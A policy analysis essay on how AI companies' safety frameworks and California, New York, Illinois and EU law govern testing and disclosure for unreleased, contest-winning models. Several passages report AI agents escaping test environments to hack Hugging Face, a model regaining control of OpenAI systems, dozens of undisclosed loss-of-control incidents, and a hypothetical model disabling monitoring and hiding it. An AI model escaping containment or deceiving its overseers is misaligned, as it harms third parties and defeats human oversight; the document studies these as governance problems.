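OpenAI's promise to publish is narrower than its rules on testing. It promises to publish information about its results "for major deployments", including the scope of its tests, the results in each area and its reasons for deploying. It can redact or summarise this information to protect safety or intellectual property. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the post that introduced version 2, OpenAI promises to publish its findings with each frontier model release. OpenAI could therefore have fully tested the olympiad model,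 rated it High, tightened its security and said nothing publicly without breaking either commitment.

An independent analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, judged version 2 clearly better than its predecessor, partly because it gave prominence to misalignment during internal deployment. It still found the framework underspecified. The sections on safeguards generally do not say how confident OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, so the analysis did not consider them much of a commitment. The rule on internal agents has a similar problem, since OpenAI decides what is "significant" and what is a "substantial" advance.

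### Google DeepMind's rules in 2025

Google made both announcements while version 2 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), dated 4 February, was in force. Its rule on testing does not mention release. Google DeepMind "intends" to evaluate its most powerful frontier models regularly, along with any of them that might represent an exceptional increase in capability. Where appropriate, it also assesses the likelihood of dangerous capabilities before and during training.

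Testing "regularly" does not require Google to test every model. It sets its early warning thresholds far enough below its critical capability levels that a test should give a warning before a later model reaches one between rounds of testing. This works if progress is steady, but a sudden jump could take a model past both levels between tests, which is presumably why the policy singles out exceptional increases.

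Google followed this reasoning for the version of Deep Think it released in August, which it tested in full because of its "exceptional differences" from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gold-medal version was even stronger and almost certainly among Google's most powerful models, so Google's policy applied to it more clearly than OpenAI's policy applied to its own olympiad model. If the gold-medal version was the same model with more time to think, as Google might have replied, testing the released model with extra computing time would have served the same purpose.

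The rules on safeguards were looser. If a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google must prepare a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk far enough. Under version 2, a company body had to approve the safety case only before "general availability", which Google defined as public deployment for production use without significant restrictions on users. Giving the gold version to a small group of mathematicians did not meet that definition. Google could therefore have given them a model above a critical level without this approval, although it would still have had to analyse the risk once the model set off an early warning.

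Google changed this rule on 22 September 2025, five days after announcing its ICPC result. Version 3 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) requires an approved safety case before any external deployment of a model that has reached a critical capability level for misuse. This would include deployment to trusted testers. Google can still consider how many people would get access, since small private deployments may pose much less risk.

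Version 3 of Google's policy also ties the full risk assessment to a new model's first external deployment. Later versions of the model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. Google checks for such changes with more routine evaluations, such as automated benchmarks, which it may run on several candidate versions after a training run. Winning gold where a related model won only bronze looks like a material improvement, but the policy leaves that judgement to Google.

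In announcing the new version, Google DeepMind (2025) said it was extending its safety-case reviews to large-scale internal deployments because these can also pose a risk when a model is very good at AI research. A model reaches the first critical level in that area only if it has already helped speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates. The released Deep Think was below even the early warning threshold. If the gold version was no better at AI research, Google staff could have used it widely without triggering a review under the new rule.

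Neither version of the framework requires Google to publish test results. If a model poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google aims to share information with the appropriate government authorities and may also consider telling other organisations. The twenty-page Deep Think card therefore went well beyond what the framework required.

Google issued version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 April 2026, the newest version listed on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page. It introduced Tracked Capability Levels alongside the Critical Capability Levels and a stricter form of the basic security standard. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the update an improvement but finds its new section on governance thin. According to the analysis, the framework still relies on Google's own judgement, with limited outside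 accountability.

| Policy | Unreleased models to test for dangerous capabilities | Safeguards that apply before general release | Duty to publish results |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 (April 2025) | Significant internal agents that advance the frontier; models in development if forecasts justify it | Security controls at High; further safeguards during development at Critical | For major deployments |
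| Google DeepMind, version 2 (February 2025) | Most powerful models, regularly; exceptional increases in capability | Security measures at critical levels | None |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | New models before first external deployment; later versions that are materially better | Security measures at critical levels; safety case before any external deployment and, for AI research, large-scale internal deployment | None |

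### Whether either company broke its rules

To show a breach, an outsider would need evidence that a policy covered a contest model and that the company failed to test it. There is no such evidence for either company. Both companies' frameworks allowed them to run the tests without publishing the results, and they may have done so.

It is unclear whether Google ran the tests on the gold version of Deep Think. It was preparing the released version at about the same time, so it had the tests and experts available, but this does not show that it used them on the gold version. Even if Google didn't test it, that might not have clearly breached its policy, which only stated an intention. For OpenAI, it is also unclear whether the policy applied.

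Either company could have settled much of this with one sentence. OpenAI could have said that its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the experimental model, or had decided that the framework did not cover it, without revealing anything about how the model worked. A reader of the framework could not tell which of these had happened, or whether anyone had considered the question.

A gap in the policies is easier to establish than a breach of them. Both companies tied their publication rules to a model's release, while their testing rules extended unevenly to earlier stages. The companies could therefore announce a contest result showing that an unreleased model was unusually capable without having to explain what they had done about it.

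### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published companies' answers to a survey that asked about testing before "broad internal deployment". That term implies wider use than a few researchers trying out a model, so the answers may not describe how OpenAI or Google handled their contest entrants. But they do show that companies differed in how they treated models their own staff were using.

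The institute asked what level of safety testing each company required before staff could use a frontier model widely. OpenAI chose none of the standard options. It repeated the passage in its Preparedness Framework about models that have reached, or are likely to reach, the Critical threshold, and added that it had no such models. It left out the most relevant part of the policy, the rule that significant internal agents can require testing even when their capabilities are well below that threshold. OpenAI may still have run tests, but it did not indicate what a model that had reached only the High threshold had to pass before employees could use it.

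Another company said it had no formal risk-management requirements for internal deployment, while one said it required the same effort as for external deployment. One company said outside testers had finished their work before broad internal deployment, and one said they had finished after. In a third case, outside testers had completed the evaluations for hacking, scheming and situational awareness (a model's ability to work out facts about its own circumstances) before that deployment.

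The survey also listed safeguards for internal use. Two companies said they restricted staff access to helpful-only models, and one of them said it also kept records of all internal inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. No company selected analysing all internal interactions for abnormal activity, or monitoring and correcting suspicious outputs live. OpenAI referred back to its earlier answer, and another company wrote that its safeguards depended on the product and the type of harm, so either may have had monitoring that it did not list.

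These accounts come from the companies themselves. The lack of monitoring looks more serious after the Hugging Face break-in. By mid-2026, OpenAI was monitoring most of its internal coding work, but not the tests from which its agents escaped.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic published a full system card for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 without putting the model on general release. The card disclosed a large increase in hacking ability, which was the company's main reason for holding the model back. Anthropic instead gave it to selected organisations for defensive security work.

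Anthropic's system card let readers learn what the model could do, and why Anthropic thought it too dangerous for everyone to have, even though they couldn't use it. This undermines the argument that a system card only makes sense for a public product. Publishing the card did show potential thieves that the model was valuable, but announcing that a model won a gold medal does the same.

The Mythos Preview card is an imperfect precedent for the contest models. Outside organisations had access to Mythos Preview, so it had been deployed externally in the literal sense, and the card came out in time for that deployment. Google's gold version, which went to outside mathematicians, is closer to Mythos Preview in this respect than OpenAI's olympiad model, which had no known outside users.

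The card was also late in that Anthropic had already been using the model internally for at least six weeks. During those weeks, Mythos Preview had no system card, and Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not extend to a model this capable. The delay mattered little if the main danger was misuse by the public, but if it was theft, or a misaligned model working on Anthropic's own code, much of the early risk had passed before the card appeared.

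A public risk report that covers a group of models, as Anthropic's do, can include an internal model before it becomes a product, but only if the developer defines the group broadly enough.

### A mathematical result followed by a safety warning

OpenAI's work on the Erdős unit distance conjecture is a closer parallel to the olympiad. The mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart on a flat surface grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reports that OpenAI credited the conjecture's disproof to work with a model that its staff had been using on long, open-ended tasks.

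In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during limited internal use the model had failed in new ways that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, then used the failures to build new tests, improved the model's alignment, and added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. Before restoring limited access, it also gave staff more ability to see and control what the model was doing.

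OpenAI traced the problem to the model's persistence, which made it good at mathematics but also harder to supervise. A model that works on a hard problem for a long time can solve things that others give up on, but it also has more opportunities to do something its user did not want. This is much more direct evidence than anything available in 2025 that a model with safety problems can produce an impressive mathematical result, and that the usual tests may miss those problems.

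These failures weaken the idea that a research model needs no safety account until it becomes a product. OpenAI learned about them by letting employees use the model, and outsiders learned about them only because OpenAI chose to write about them. They do not show that the 2025 olympiad model had the same problems, since that model had no tools and gave up on problem 6.

### What OpenAI changed in 2026

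On 28 May 2026, OpenAI added a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets new legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) said that day that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The new policy sets a much lower threshold for harm, which includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also adds harmful manipulation and loss of control to the risks covered.

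OpenAI's policy still has limited coverage of unreleased models. It applies to models deployed externally and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI publishes details of its assessments in a system card or other reporting when a model launches, so a repeat of the 2025 olympiad announcement would not require a system card under this policy either.

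OpenAI went further in August, when it disclosed a possible danger in Astra, a model it was preparing to launch. On the evening of 6 August, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the model, and it announced this the next day. It explained what the Critical threshold meant, listed new security measures, and said that it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them. It also planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

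The announcement was short and gave no scores, so outsiders could not check the conclusion. It stated that Astra had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. It did not mention the separate incident of 19 July, in which a model from the same family regained control of part of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI may not have traced that incident yet. Even so, the announcement shows that a company can publish a preliminary safety finding within a day, long before a system card is ready.

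On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described new rules for models still in training. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the compute used to run the monitored models.

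These rules depend on a model's capability and its access to tools, whether or not OpenAI intends to release it. They would cover a future contest model that runs code, as the ICPC system did, if it were capable enough, but not one that only writes proofs. This distinction makes sense for preventing break-ins, though it does not address theft or the use of a model's proofs to train its successors.

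The strongest promise in the Preparedness Framework also applied to Astra. Version 2 requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. On 18 August 2026 it still described an update as future work, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold for hacking.

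OpenAI had missed its own expectation about updating the framework. It is less clear whether it broke its promise to halt. It had paused a significant amount of work on Astra and set stricter security rules, but let training and tests that met those rules continue. If the new rules count as the specified Critical standard, OpenAI kept its promise, though a critic could fairly object that it wrote the standard after it needed one.

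By late September, OpenAI had argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration, and said it was working on a framework to implement the practice. OpenAI trained its 2025 olympiad model with reinforcement learning, so under this proposal a similar unreleased model would need such a document before anyone knew how it would do in a contest. However, producing the document would not commit a company to publishing it.

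OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides the company's safeguards into three stages. During research, OpenAI contains models in isolated environments. For internal deployment, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely, and for external deployment, it adds protection against large-scale misuse. The safeguards for an olympiad model would therefore depend on when OpenAI decided it had moved from research to internal deployment.

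## What the law requires for a model that is announced but not released

Suppose a large California-based developer with annual revenue well over $500 million announces in December 2026 that one of its models has won a gold medal. Its engineers use the model to write code, but nobody outside the company has access to it. California law does not require the company to publish a safety report on the model. The company must have a public safety framework that covers internal use, and it must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risks from that use. EU law may require more, depending on whether the internal use counts as placing the model on the market.

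Very little of this law applied to the 2025 contest results. California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, twelve days after the companies announced their ICPC results, and the law took effect in January 2026. The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025, after the olympiad announcements but before the ICPC ones. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission would enforce full compliance, including through fines, only from 2 August 2026.

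Models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Google released its public version of Deep Think on 1 August 2025, so that version may qualify for the extra two years if it was available in the EU that day and counts as a separate model. GPT-5 came out on 7 August, too late to qualify.

### What a developer must publish under SB 53

The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That total includes later reinforcement learning. The 2025 announcements gave no computing figures, so outsiders could not have told whether the contest models exceeded that threshold. A specialised system like AlphaProof might fall outside the definition because it was not designed for general use, but a company that advertises its contest model as general-purpose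 would struggle to argue this.

The law applies to a developer once it starts training a frontier model, but most of what the developer must publish depends on whether it deploys the model. A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must give the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, and summarise the company's catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

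"Deploying" a model means making it available to a third party. The developer in our example has not done that, so it does not have to publish a transparency report, however capable the model is or however widely the company advertises it. Entering a contest does not count as deployment if the company runs the model itself, because the organisers receive only the model's answers.

The company must still publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and explain how the company protects the weights of unreleased models from theft.

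SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, with a penalty of up to $1 million for violations. In 2025, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks were voluntary, so breaking one would mainly have hurt the company's reputation. Now the state's attorney general can sue. But developers write these frameworks themselves, and SB 53 does not set the capability thresholds or specify the tests. A company whose framework has a loose rule on research models can comply by following that rule.

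### The meaning of "extensively"

The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". SB 53 does not define "extensively". Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that it could refer to how long or how much a company uses a model, how closely it integrates the model with other systems, or how much it relies on the model's output.

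A whole engineering department that writes code with a model is probably using it extensively, while three researchers who run it on olympiad problems for a few weeks probably are not. Cases in between are harder to judge, and the number of employees using the model may be a poor guide. Few people at OpenAI used the research model behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, but it powered most of the roughly 700 agents that took part.

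The lack of a definition for "extensive" matters less than Kwon and Casper suggest, because the word appears only in the rule on reviewing assessments. The duty to send the state summaries applies to "internal use", whether or not it is extensive. A developer could reasonably decide that a small trial was not extensive and still have to include the trial in its next summary. "Internal use" is also undefined, so a company might argue that running a model on a contest is testing rather than use.

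### What the state learns in confidence

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer tells the office in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule. Announcing a contest result doesn't change when a summary is due. If a developer announces a medal in mid-December, the relevant summary might arrive in March, or the September summary might already have covered the model.

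The office receives only a summary, without the underlying test results. SB 53 does not expressly require a separate summary for each model, so an official might be unable to tell which findings concerned the model that won the medal. The words "any assessment" could also mean that a company with no assessment has nothing to send, though it might then be breaking its own framework. The public cannot obtain the summaries, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law.

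Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These rules cover unreleased models, but theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury. If thieves copied the gold-medal model and nobody had yet been harmed, the company would not have to report the theft as an incident. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm.

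One category of reportable incident, which does not require injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception are excepted. If the model in our example disabled the monitoring on an engineer's coding task and hid this, the company might well have to report it, even though it had not released the model.

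SB 53 protects employees who tell the attorney general that their company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. A researcher who trained the contest model and was worried by what it did might not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law could still apply.

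### The ban on false statements

Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also must not mislead about how they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

This ban hardly affects a post that reports only a contest score. It would apply if the company added that it had tested the model under its framework and found no serious danger. Outsiders could then trust that claim more than a similar one from 2025, because a false claim could cost the company up to $1 million. But the ban also gives a cautious company a small reason to leave the claim out, since it is hard to break the rule by saying nothing about risk.

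### Whether selected mathematicians count as a third party

If the developer lets twenty mathematicians use the model, as Google did with its gold-medal version of Deep Think in 2025, the developer has deployed the model under SB 53 unless an exception applies. The mathematicians are third parties, and the law sets no minimum number of outside users. The main exception covers access whose "primary purpose" is developing or evaluating the model.

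The exception covers mathematicians who are given access to find the model's weaknesses and report back, but not those who mainly want to prove their own theorems. For the second group, the company should have published a transparency report by the day they got access. Arrangements usually mix the two purposes, as when a mathematician spends a month on a research problem with the model and then tells the company where it went wrong.

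Calling the mathematicians "trusted testers" helps the company's case, but a court would presumably look at what the mathematicians did. The company would have a stronger claim to the exception if it had told them to complete set tasks and return written feedback. The exception would be harder to defend if they had no duty to give feedback and published papers based on the model's proofs.

A contest version also may not be new enough to need its own report. SB 53 requires a report for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, and the developer's framework describes how it decides what counts. Google called its released Deep Think a variation of the gold-medal model. A company in that position could try to argue that an existing report already covered both models, despite the large difference in their olympiad scores.

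### What New York and Illinois add

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it would not yet apply to a model announced in December 2026. It would apply a few weeks later if the company was still using the model and had developed or operated it at least partly in New York.

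Amendments to New York's RAISE Act replaced much of its original text with wording from California's SB 53, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Both laws define deployment the same way, so a purely internal model still needs no public report. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* differs from SB 53 in several ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred. A company needs the regulator's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months. Penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million.

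New York also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the company, its main owners and its contacts, but not its models, so the regulator would not learn from it that a medal-winning model existed. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections.

Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its most important addition is an annual independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires one. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists the same requirement as California to summarize the risks of internal use every three months, and the same 72-hour limit as New York for reporting incidents.

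The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that passed the state Senate, gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted ones. They check, among other things, whether the developer has followed its framework and sent its internal-use summaries. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. An auditor could find out whether a developer had assessed its unreleased contest model as its framework required, and the public might learn of a serious failure, but too late to help anyone judge a medal announced in 2026.

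The Senate's version also widens the exception for outside access to cover "researching" a model. This appears to help companies that want to share a model with academics whose research is about the model itself. The exception would cover a computer scientist who studies how the model writes proofs but, at least on a literal reading, not a number theorist who uses it to write one.

### When the EU treats a model as being on the market

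The EU AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. According to the Commission, the provider must notify it within two weeks of a model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. It is unclear whether these duties apply to a model that the developer keeps to itself.

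The Act's text, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, defines "placing on the market" as first making a model or system available on the EU market. "Putting into service" applies to AI systems and includes supplying one for the company's "own use". A model is only one part of a system, which also needs something like a user interface. So an internal coding tool is a system, and a company can put it into service without selling it.

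Under Recital 97, an explanatory passage near the start of the Act, a model should count as placed on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems* gives the full text. Kwon and Casper conclude that this would bring most models used for work inside a company under the Act, because such use normally requires tools and connections that turn the model into a system. On this reading, the developer in our example would have had to meet the EU's duties once its engineers in Paris, say, started coding with the model. If the engineers were all in San Francisco, the case would be weaker, since the Act concerns the EU market.

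A narrower reading relies on the recital's next sentence, which excludes models that a company uses for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that writing code is an internal process, and that its engineers could have written the code themselves. That argument gets harder to make as the engineers rely more on the model. Kwon and Casper cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that AI generated roughly 90% of the company's internal code.

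The Commission takes a position between these two in its FAQ. It treats a model used internally as placed on the market if the process it is used for is essential to providing a product or service to others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that generates training data for a public chatbot might count, but one that helps a few engineers tidy up old code probably would not. The Commission says in the FAQ that its guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

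The recital also says that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. This could mean that the exception for internal processes does not apply to the most powerful models, a group that would include almost any gold-medal entrant. But "relevant" could also mean only the duties that apply once a model is on the market. In either case, the recital is not decisive, because recitals help courts interpret an EU law but do not create duties by themselves.

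### The research exemptions

If the company used its model only to solve contest problems, it would have a much better defence. The Act, in AGORA's copy, does not apply to research, testing or development before a model is placed on the market or put into service. Recital 97 also excludes models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping before they are placed on the market. Training a model on mathematics and entering it in an olympiad fits this description well. Publicising the result may help the company's business, but it does not make the model available to anyone.

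The Act also exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think this exemption is meant for cases such as models that researchers build to study safety, and that it should not cover a company using AI to speed up work on its commercial models. They also read the exclusion for earlier research and testing as ending when the company starts to use the system internally. Under that interpretation, our developer's contest work would be exempt but its coding work would not, even though both use the same model.

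Sources also disagree about when the duties begin for a model that does reach the market. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* reads the Commission's guidelines as applying the duties from the start of pre-training. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, emphasises that the duties begin when the model first becomes available on the EU market. It found no significant explanation of how they work during development.

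These two views are compatible. Release may bring a model under the Act, and its developer may then have to show that it managed the risks from the beginning. A company that expects to release its contest model would therefore be wise to assess it early. A company that never intends to release its model might conclude that it has no duties, although the model is just as dangerous if someone steals it.

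### Why detailed model reports come late

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lets developers voluntarily show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), companies that sign agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development. They run quicker evaluations at "trigger points", which they can define by training compute, stage of development, or the computing power a model uses when it runs. The last option suits contest models because the extra computing time they use can make an old test result unreliable.

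The most detailed document, the Model Report, comes later. The developer must give it to the Commission's AI Office by the time it places the model on the market, or up to 15 business days afterwards if it supplies an interim version first. The report contains all relevant evaluation results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and a description of the safeguards. It is similar to a system card but written for a regulator. The Code commits companies to publish summaries only "as necessary".

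This timing follows from the design of the Act, which regulates products. The Model Report must explain why a model's systemic risks are acceptable, and the developer must finish a full assessment before it puts the model on sale. Neither has a fixed deadline if the model is not sold. According to Kwon and Casper, the AI Office mainly receives a high-level framework for models that stay inside the company. This is slightly inconsistent with their view that most such models count as being on the market under Recital 97, because those models would then need a Model Report too.

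Under the Code, the AI Office gets some indirect information about unreleased models. The report on a released model must describe in general terms how the company plans to develop it over the next six months, and how more advanced models may differ. It must also cover developments that change the overall risk, such as a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to read. If OpenAI's olympiad model had such a problem, and the same techniques had gone into a released model, the AI Office might have learned of it from the released model's report.

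Developers must also update a Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to think its safety justification no longer holds. Possible grounds include further training, new tools or more computing time. This requirement could apply to a contest entrant that is a stronger version of a model already on sale, as Google's gold-medal Deep Think appeared to be by September 2025, but not to an entirely new experimental model. However, the company decides whether a change is large enough to require an update, and it could argue that a version nobody outside the company can use has not affected the risks of the version on sale.

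The Code's rules on incidents are broader than California's. A developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights, even if nobody is hurt. The limit is two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These rules cover a model's whole life. But the same dispute about the Act's scope leaves it unclear whether they bind a company for a model it never places on the market.

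For the company in our example, with a model that only its own staff use, the main requirements are as follows.

| Law | Information for the public | Information for the authorities | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework that covers internal use | Summary of any internal-use risk assessment | Every three months by default; critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Framework that covers internal use | Same summary; statement identifying the developer | Every three months by default; critical incidents within 72 hours |
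| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Audit findings, from 2028 | Same summary | Every three months by default; critical incidents within 72 hours |
| EU, if internal use is not market placement | Nothing specific to the model | Probably no Model Report | No fixed date |
| EU, if internal use is market placement | Summary of the Model Report where necessary | Full Model Report, for companies that signed the Code | By market placement; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |

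### Three gaps in the rules

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules, California's SB 53, the RAISE Act and a proposed federal law, and found three gaps in how they handle internal use. One is unclear scope, as with the word "extensively" in SB 53 and Recital 97 in the EU rules. In an extreme example, the federal proposal would let the government demand a developer's code, training data and weights, but its ban on deploying noncompliant models would apply only when a model leaves the developer's custody.

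Another gap is that the rules call for assessments at fixed times, while a company can change an internal model every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a developer assesses in January, then trains further and connects to new tools throughout February. Each change may look too small to report, but by March the model could be much more capable. OpenAI's olympiad model shows that this is realistic. Wei said the final push before the contest took a couple of months, so a quarterly summary could have described the model as it was before that work and left out the result.

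They also argue that regulators know too little about internal models, and may be unable to ask about a model they do not know exists. By contrast, US government inspectors work on site in the nuclear industry, and drug companies must submit trial protocols before testing on people.

A gold-medal announcement partly fills this last gap, because regulators everywhere can learn from it that the model exists and is unusually capable. They still lack a clear power to see the evidence. Under SB 53, California's emergency office receives summaries and incident reports but has no independent way to check them. The audits in Illinois should help from 2028, but Kwon and Casper were writing before the law requiring them passed.

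### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Regulators can also use older laws that apply whether or not a model is deployed. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the break-in at Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses the company of ignoring warning signs, failing to monitor its experiments adequately and misleading the public about its safety practices. The suit relies on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Xinhua's account does not mention SB 53.

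According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has ruled on these allegations. Even if the figures are right, SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report most of the incidents, because losing control of a model counts under that law only if someone is hurt or the deception category applies. The case may therefore show whether a company can break general consumer law by describing its safety practices favourably while leaving out such failures.

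The state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices and return any profits from them, plus $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. The penalty per violation is far below SB 53's maximum, but the total depends on how the court counts violations. If Bonta wins on the claim that OpenAI misled the public, other developers will have to be more careful when describing the safety of models in testing. Such a ruling would affect a bare contest announcement less, because it makes no safety claim that a court could compare with the company's records.

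### The European investigations

The European Commission may soon have to take a position on the research exemption. On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. In October, The Next Web had reported in "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports" that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argued that the research exemption put such testing outside the Act.

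The Act's plain wording supports the view that it does not cover unreleased models, because it excludes "testing" before market placement. But the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could argue that it designed a closed test and never meant its agents to reach the internet, and the Commission could reply that the agents attacked a real company's systems, whatever OpenAI had intended.

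The Commission has a simpler argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered a small share of the agents and was already public. If it was on the EU market, OpenAI's tests of it did not come before market placement, so the exclusion would not obviously apply to them. It is harder to make the argument about the research model behind most of the attack, which is also closer to an olympiad model that a company announces but does not release.

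## Which event should oblige a developer to disclose

No rule in force in July 2025 obliged OpenAI to publish anything about the safety of its olympiad model. Whether a better rule would have done so depends mostly on its disclosure trigger, the event that obliges a developer to publish or report. The table applies five possible triggers to that model.

| Trigger | When a document on OpenAI's olympiad model would have been due |
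|---|---|
| External release | On release, if OpenAI ever released it |
| Internal deployment | Before the contest, if use by the research team counted; otherwise when the model began privileged work, if it ever did |
| Fixed calendar | By about 30 September 2025, if quarterly reports had to cover internal models |
| Capability lead over released models | In the same quarterly report at the earliest, and only if the lead counted as large enough |
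| Public announcement | On 19 July 2025, or by 19 August if the company had a month to prepare it |

### Release

Anthropic's July 2025 proposal, a typical release-based rule, would require a system card at deployment. It would apply only to the largest developers, with suggested cutoffs of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. OpenAI was well above both. Anthropic argued for light and flexible requirements because evaluation methods go out of date within months. It also thought that published cards would help policymakers decide whether stricter rules were needed.

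Under this proposal, OpenAI would not have had to publish a card for the olympiad model in July 2025. It would still have had to publish its safety framework and certify that it was following it, and lying about its compliance would have been illegal. The public would have learned a little from the certificate about unreleased models, but only those the framework covered, which may not have included this one. The next card due would have been GPT-5's in August, which mainly covered that model's fast and reasoning versions.

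The main advantage of requiring disclosure at release is that developers already test models and write cards beforehand, so a new requirement can be added to an existing process. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, accepts this but thinks release is a bad moment because AI companies are often in a great hurry to release models. If a document can hold up a release, staff will be under heavy pressure to finish it on time, even if it is poor, and safety researchers will waste effort in the rush. OpenAI ran the dangerous-capability tests in the o1 system card on an earlier version than the one it released, which is consistent with this worry, though there could be other reasons for it.

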